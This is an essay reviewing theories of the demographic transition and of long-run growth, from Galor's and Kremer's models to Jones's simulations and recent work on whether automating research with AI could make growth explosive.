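Gary Becker argued in 1960 that rising income reduced fertility by making parents' time more valuable. If so, fertility should have fallen first in richer countries. Galor (2011), in *The Demographic Transition*, objects that it began to fall in the 1870s in Western European countries with very different incomes. In 1870, income per person was about 60 percent of the English level in Germany, about 40 percent in Sweden and Norway, and a third in Finland. Galor also cites a study of many countries from 1870 to 2000, which found that higher income was associated with higher fertility, and more education with lower fertility, when other factors were held constant.

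Galor suggests that these countries changed together because their economies were growing at similar rates, from 1.0 percent a year in the United Kingdom to 1.6 percent in Germany. This fits a theory in which parents respond to the speed of change. But the range is too narrow to show that faster growth brings an earlier decline in fertility.

Falling child mortality is another possible explanation for the fall in fertility, because parents need fewer births to have the same number of surviving children. But mortality in England began to fall in the 1730s, about 140 years before the sharp drop in fertility, and births rose for much of the time in between. The number of surviving children also fell, but in *Controversy and Consensus on the Demographic Transition*, Vogl (2026) reports broad agreement that lower child mortality reduces births but not surviving children. When Sweden introduced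 smallpox vaccination, for example, parents had fewer births but no fewer surviving children.

The evidence that higher women's wages reduced fertility is stronger. Suppose a husband and wife each earn 50 and the wife does all the childcare. If her wage doubles, the income she gives up to care for a child doubles, but household income rises by only half, so the couple has a reason to have fewer children. In Sweden, higher butter prices raised the wages of women, who did much of the dairy work, and fertility fell. Galor sees this effect as reinforcing his own explanation, because growing demand for skills also increased women's education and pay.

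France is harder for Galor to explain. He dates the start of its fertility decline to the 1870s, but Vogl dates it to the late eighteenth century, around Paris. That was earlier than in England, although France industrialised later. Recent studies that Vogl reviews find that fertility fell first in parts of France that had become less religious, and in places where the Revolution had forced a change in inheritance rules. Smaller families then spread through Europe, first to regions with cultural and linguistic ties to France.

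Ideas may also explain some of the timing of the fall in fertility that Galor attributes to industry. After a British court case in 1877 boosted the birth control movement, fertility fell sharply in Britain and among culturally British households in Canada, South Africa and the United States. People in those countries had different jobs and schools but could read the same news. Vogl concludes that economic change altered how many children parents wanted, while culture affected when and where they acted on that preference. This is compatible with Galor and Weil's mechanism, but it makes it hard to tell from the fall in births when demand for skills rose.

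### A century of growth before smaller families

Modern growth in England began around 1780, about a hundred years before fertility visibly fell. Galor argues that industry needed few educated workers at first and that demand for skills rose strongly only in the second phase of industrialisation. The model also allows for a delay, since births and schooling can rise together while parents are still poor. Average schooling in England and Wales more than doubled between those born in the first years of the nineteenth century and those born in the 1850s, before fertility peaked. But if early industry needed few skills, education cannot have caused much of the early acceleration, so population size or something outside the model must have caused it.

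In *Malthus to modernity*, Clark and Cummins (2015) narrow the gap by showing that fertility in the English middle and upper classes fell much earlier, around the time of the Industrial Revolution. But these couples may not have been choosing smaller families. In later work on marriages between 1780 and 1879, Clark and Cummins found no sign that parents aimed for a particular number of children.

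### Did larger families educate their children less?

That later work, Clark and Cummins's *The Child Quality-Quantity Tradeoff, England, 1780-1880* (2016), is also the most direct challenge to the theory. They traced 10,000 men with rare surnames and their 59,000 children. Because couples did not control their fertility, family size was largely a matter of luck. Comparing large and small families should therefore show how an extra child affected the others. Each additional sibling reduced the share of sons in skilled occupations by only about 0.9 percentage points. Effects on education and health were also small.

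In work summarised in the University of Copenhagen's *Fecundity, Fertility, and the Formation of Human Capital*, Marc Klemp and Jacob Weisdorf had found a much stronger trade-off in English parish records. Children of less fertile parents had fewer siblings and were more likely to learn to read and to enter skilled work. Klemp and Weisdorf estimated that each additional sibling lowered the chance of skilled work by 7.9 percentage points. Four fewer siblings would therefore raise it by more than 30 points, compared with less than 4 by Clark and Cummins's estimate. Klemp and Weisdorf's estimate is based on 652 people and has a wide margin of error. When Clark and Cummins applied the same method to about ten times as many people, they got 0.8 points per sibling.

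Galor had already answered similar findings from modern Norway and Israel, where the birth of twins did little harm to the other children's education. He argued that an unexpected child is a poor test of the theory, which concerns how parents respond when schooling becomes more valuable. Parents with money to leave may keep paying for education and reduce inheritances instead. Clark and Cummins found this pattern among rich families, where children with more siblings died less wealthy. But poor parents had no inheritance to reduce, and their children's education and occupations hardly suffered either. Galor and Weil's model has no inheritances, so in it an unexpected child would reduce the other children's schooling.

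A better test would measure how the number of children parents have responds to a change in the value of schooling. The campaign against hookworm in the American South around 1910 came close to providing one. The disease made it harder for children to benefit from school, but it rarely killed them and few adults had it. Galor reports that fertility fell when the campaign removed the disease and schooling became more worthwhile. Parents there responded as the theory predicts, although better health, not faster technological change, raised the value of schooling.

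## Calculations and simulations with harder research and chosen fertility

Jones changed how people produce ideas in Kremer's model, while Galor and Weil changed how technology affects population. Harder research weakens the feedback between population and technology, and on some estimates it stops growth from accelerating. The fall in fertility matters more because when richer parents have fewer children, better technology no longer leads to a larger population.

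### Harder research in a Malthusian world

Kremer worked out the first case himself, using an early version of Jones's equation. Suppose a fixed share of people do research, so that the number of researchers is proportional to population p. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to p^λ / A^(1−φ). In the Malthusian regime, A must itself be proportional to p^(1−α), because that is the technology needed to keep p people at the old standard of living. Substituting for A gives

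growth rate of p is proportional to p^(λ − (1−α)(1−φ))

The λ in the exponent represents the benefit of more researchers. The term subtracted from it arises because a larger population needs better technology to support it, and better technology makes the next percentage improvement harder to find. Growth accelerates if the exponent is positive. With λ = 1 and α = 2/3, the results are as follows.

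| φ | 1 − φ | Exponent on population | Effect of a doubled population on its growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | doubles |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/6 | rises by 78% |
| 0 | 1 | 2/3 | rises by 59% |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | no change |
| −2.4 | 3.4 | −0.13 | falls by 9% |

When φ is 0, each researcher adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, but growth still accelerates. If the first doubling of the population takes a thousand years, the next takes 630 years instead of the 500 in Kremer's simple model, and infinitely many doublings take about 2,700 years in total instead of 2,000. Growth accelerates because a Malthusian population with these parameter values grows three times as fast as technology, so the number of researchers rises faster than research gets harder.

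The economy-wide estimate from recent American data is much less favourable to accelerating growth. Jones puts 1 − φ at about 3 if λ = 1, which makes the exponent zero, so population grows at a constant percentage rate. A different value of λ would not make the exponent positive, because the data mainly determine the ratio (1 − φ)/λ, and that ratio would have to be below 1/(1 − α), which is also 3. Garfinkel had similarly warned in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Kremer's model may no longer predict accelerating growth once newer data are used for a key parameter.

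The result is just as sensitive to the importance of land. Kremer notes that land's exponent could be as low as 0.1 once the model includes capital. In that case φ = 0 gives an exponent of 0.9, and even 1 − φ = 3 gives 0.7.

The modern estimate is also probably a poor guide to the distant past. It comes from paid research in the United States since the 1930s, whereas farmers and craftsmen made most earlier improvements in the course of their work. Even modern technologies differ widely, so there is little reason to expect one value to hold for ten thousand years. Jones also suspects that official figures undercount research. If firms gradually replaced informal tinkering with laboratories, measured research rose faster than actual research, and the estimate of 1 − φ is too high.

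In his history of farming, Garfinkel argues that Kremer's model overstates how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times. To the extent that he is right, we can learn little about φ from the ancient population record.

### Kremer's estimates of λ and φ

The population record alone cannot separate λ from φ, because many pairs of values give the same exponent. At the suggestion of the economist Robert Lucas, Kremer added a second equation from the modern period. He assumed that technology was growing at its long-run rate of λn/(1 − φ), with technology growth at 2 percent a year and population growth in the leading economies at 1 percent. This makes λ twice as large as 1 − φ. For the historical period he took the exponent on population to be 1, so

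λ − (1 − φ)/3 = 1

Together the two equations give φ = 2/5 and λ = 6/5. A λ above 1 means that twice as many people produce more than twice as many ideas, here about 2.3 times as many. Kremer argued for this by citing Kuznets's point that innovation is concentrated in cities, where people can specialise and exchange ideas more easily. But λ was meant to capture duplicated work, which would put it below 1 unless the benefits of contact outweigh the duplication.

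Jones objected that Kremer had left out the share of effort that people devote to innovation. If that share rose along with population, Kremer's estimate of λ is too high because it includes the effect of both. If, for example, the share doubled each time the population quadrupled, research effort would rise with p^1.5, and the same two equations would give λ = 3/4 and φ = 5/8.

The modern equation is also doubtful, because Jones does not think postwar growth was at its long-run rate. In his rough accounting, new ideas added about 1 percent a year to American income per person, and growth in the labour force explains only a third of that. This puts the ratio (1 − φ)/λ at 3, while Kremer's values put it at 1/2. With a ratio of 3 and α = 2/3, the exponent on population is zero for any λ, so these values cannot reproduce the acceleration Kremer found. Either research was easier in the past,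 land mattered less than Kremer assumed, or something besides population was speeding up technology.

### Jones's simulation

Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001) combines harder research with a choice about family size. People in the model divide their time between working and raising children. When they are poor, a higher wage mainly lets them have more children, but when they are richer they have fewer, because the earnings they would give up matter more. Death rates fall as consumption rises. Inventors receive a share of output, and a larger share draws more people into innovation. Jones interprets changes in that share as changes in institutions such as property rights.

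In the simulation, the number of new ideas per year rises about 110,000-fold. Jones divides this rise into three factors that multiply together: a factor of 108 from a larger population, 245 from greater innovation effort, and 4 from spillovers, meaning that existing knowledge makes research easier. In logarithms, where the factors add, population accounts for about 40 percent of the rise, innovation effort for 48 percent and spillovers for 12 percent.

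Population therefore still matters a great deal, but Jones concludes that better rewards for inventors were the most important single factor in the transition to modern growth. When he removes the twentieth-century rise in innovation effort, the take-off still happens, but more than 300 years later. In this model, then, the feedback between population and ideas is enough to end stagnation eventually.

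The split does not show what would have happened without one of the factors. Better technology supported much of the population growth, so with less innovation effort there would also have been fewer people. For most of this history, no one recorded what share of output inventors earned. The factor of 245 is inferred from the model, and if population growth encouraged better institutions, part of that factor should be attributed to population.

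The close match between the simulation and the population record is not evidence for the model either. Jones chose a productivity shock for each period so that simulated population would exactly equal the historical estimates. Almost any model could match the record this way. The record also includes the doubtful ancient figures that Kremer used.

The forecast is a fairer test, and so far it looks wrong. In Jones's simulation, world population rises to about 25 billion, three times its present size. According to figures he later cited, women in 2015–2020 had an average of 1.7 children in high-income countries and in China, 2.2 in India and 2.5 in the world as a whole. Population growth had been slowing in high- and middle-income countries since at least 1965 and in low-income countries since 1990. For world population to triple, most of these trends would have to reverse.

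In the simulation, fertility falls only as parents' time becomes more valuable. The simulation may overestimate future births because it leaves out schooling, which reduces births further in Galor and Weil's theory.

### When income no longer raises population

Once births stop rising with income, population still affects technology, but better technology no longer produces more people. Kremer had already worked out what follows in his fuller model. If φ is below 1, technology growth may rise for a while because of earlier population growth, but it then settles at the long-run rate in Jones's equation. After allowing for crowding on the land,

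long-run growth rate of income per person = [λ/(1 − φ) − (1 − α)] × n

The bracket is positive under the same condition that made Malthusian growth accelerate. With Kremer's values, population growth of 1 percent a year raises income per person by about 1.7 percent a year. With 1 − φ = 3, λ = 1 and land's exponent at one third, the gain from new ideas and the loss from crowding cancel. Land matters less in an industrial economy, and lowering its exponent to 0.1 would make income per person grow by about 0.2 percent a year.

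How soon growth would fall to such a rate also depends on φ. Jones considers an economy where technology grows at 2 percent and the long-run rate is 1 percent. Half the gap closes in 14 years if 1 − φ is 3, but takes 203 years to close if it is 0.2. Research employment is already growing more slowly in rich countries. In the United States, its growth fell from 3.4 percent a year in 1981–2003 to 2.1 percent in 2003–2018. Adding China and Russia to the rich countries almost removes the slowdown, but much of China's research may have gone into catching up with existing technology.

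If population keeps shrinking, technological growth eventually fades toward zero. Suppose technology is growing at 1 percent a year when the number of researchers begins to fall by 0.5 percent a year. With λ = 1, all future research adds up to 200 years of research at the initial rate, so technology approaches a ceiling. The ceiling is 1.9 times the starting level with φ = −2, 4 times with φ = 1/2, and only 7.4 times even with φ = 1.

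Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" scenario, after a book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson, because living standards stagnate while humanity slowly disappears. His calculation leaves out land. In Kremer's production equation, a shrinking population would have more and more land per person, so income per person would keep rising slowly even after technology stalled. This would do little to restore rapid growth, adding less than 0.2 percent a year if α = 2/3 and population falls by 0.5 percent a year.

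Countries could put off the slowdown by employing more of their people in research. Jones estimates that under 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people are full-time researchers. Women were less than 12 percent of American inventors in 2016, and many talented people in poor countries have had no chance to do research. He estimates that having three times as many researchers would eventually produce a one-time gain in income per person of about 44 percent, and having seven times as many would produce a one-time gain of about 91 percent.

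### Researchers that output can buy

Some growth economists argue that artificial intelligence could restore the feedback between output and research that ended when people chose to have fewer children. If machines can do research, people can use extra output to build more machine researchers, however many children they choose to have.

Jones shows how this works by letting machines take over a share m of research tasks while people still produce the goods. If the stock of machines rises in proportion to output and λ = 1, then

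long-run growth rate of A = n / (1 − φ − m)

With φ = 1/2 and population growth of 1 percent, technology grows at 2 percent a year without automation and at 4 percent when machines do a quarter of the research tasks. Once machines do half the tasks, growth has no steady rate. Each improvement in technology raises income, which funds enough extra machine research to produce the next improvement sooner, and in the equations income becomes infinite at a finite date. Growth can therefore accelerate without limit even though φ is below 1.

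At the economy-wide estimate of 1 − φ = 3, however, automating all research raises long-run growth only from 0.33 to 0.5 percent. But if machines also produce all goods, including more machines, the number of workers no longer limits output. Output then grows with the stock of machines, and growth explodes for any value of φ. In a review of such models, Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, whereas automating research might not.

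AI companies can also get more researchers without buying more hardware, because the same chips can run more copies of a program if it becomes more efficient. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares these efficiency gains to population growth for AI workers. Without them, the number of automated researchers would be fixed, and growth would fade as it would with a fixed human population. Progress accelerates if each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of effective computing power. In Jones's equation, the number of doublings is λ/(1 − φ), which is 5 using the estimate for computer chips but only about a third using the estimate for the whole economy.

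Research in one field can also help others. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of sectors where, for example, better software improves hardware research and higher output pays for more research in both. Growth becomes explosive if these feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Their simulation, which they call simple, extends recent trends in AI progress. In it, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years.

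### The bottleneck reply

The main objection is that research and production consist of many tasks that depend on one another. Suppose machines do 90 percent of the work in a research project instantly, but people must still do the remaining 10 percent. Even if all the researchers move to that part, the project goes at most ten times as fast. After that, progress again depends on the number of people.

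Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build this into a model of the American economy. They assume that a large amount of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another, so the scarcest tasks, or "weak links", limit total output. Machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks, so most past growth came from automating more tasks. If firms had stopped automating new tasks after 1950, the American private sector would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023.

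Jones and Tonetti then let automation produce ideas that lead to more automation. Growth accelerates, but slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite, though not until around 2060. Income explodes only once machines have taken over the last weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones illustrates this with a computer that inverts a matrix almost instantly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

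These dates depend on how quickly firms automated tasks in the past, which nobody has measured directly. Jones and Tonetti estimated the pace by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks had been automated and when, a step they call "heroic". Their computer-industry case may also be too slow if AI automates new kinds of work faster than earlier machines did. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks exist, but find that growth can still explode if automation advances quickly enough.

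The disagreement is therefore mainly about how soon machines will be able to do the tasks that still need people. Benjamin Jones (2025), a different economist from Charles Jones, argues that the answer will vary by field, depending on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the remaining bottlenecks are. For example, software can often be tested on a computer, but a cancer treatment has to go through trials on patients.

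Some historical evidence supports the sceptics. Microscopes, computers and DNA sequencers have taken over research tasks for more than a century, yet American growth has not accelerated. But as Charles Jones acknowledges, growth might have slowed without them.
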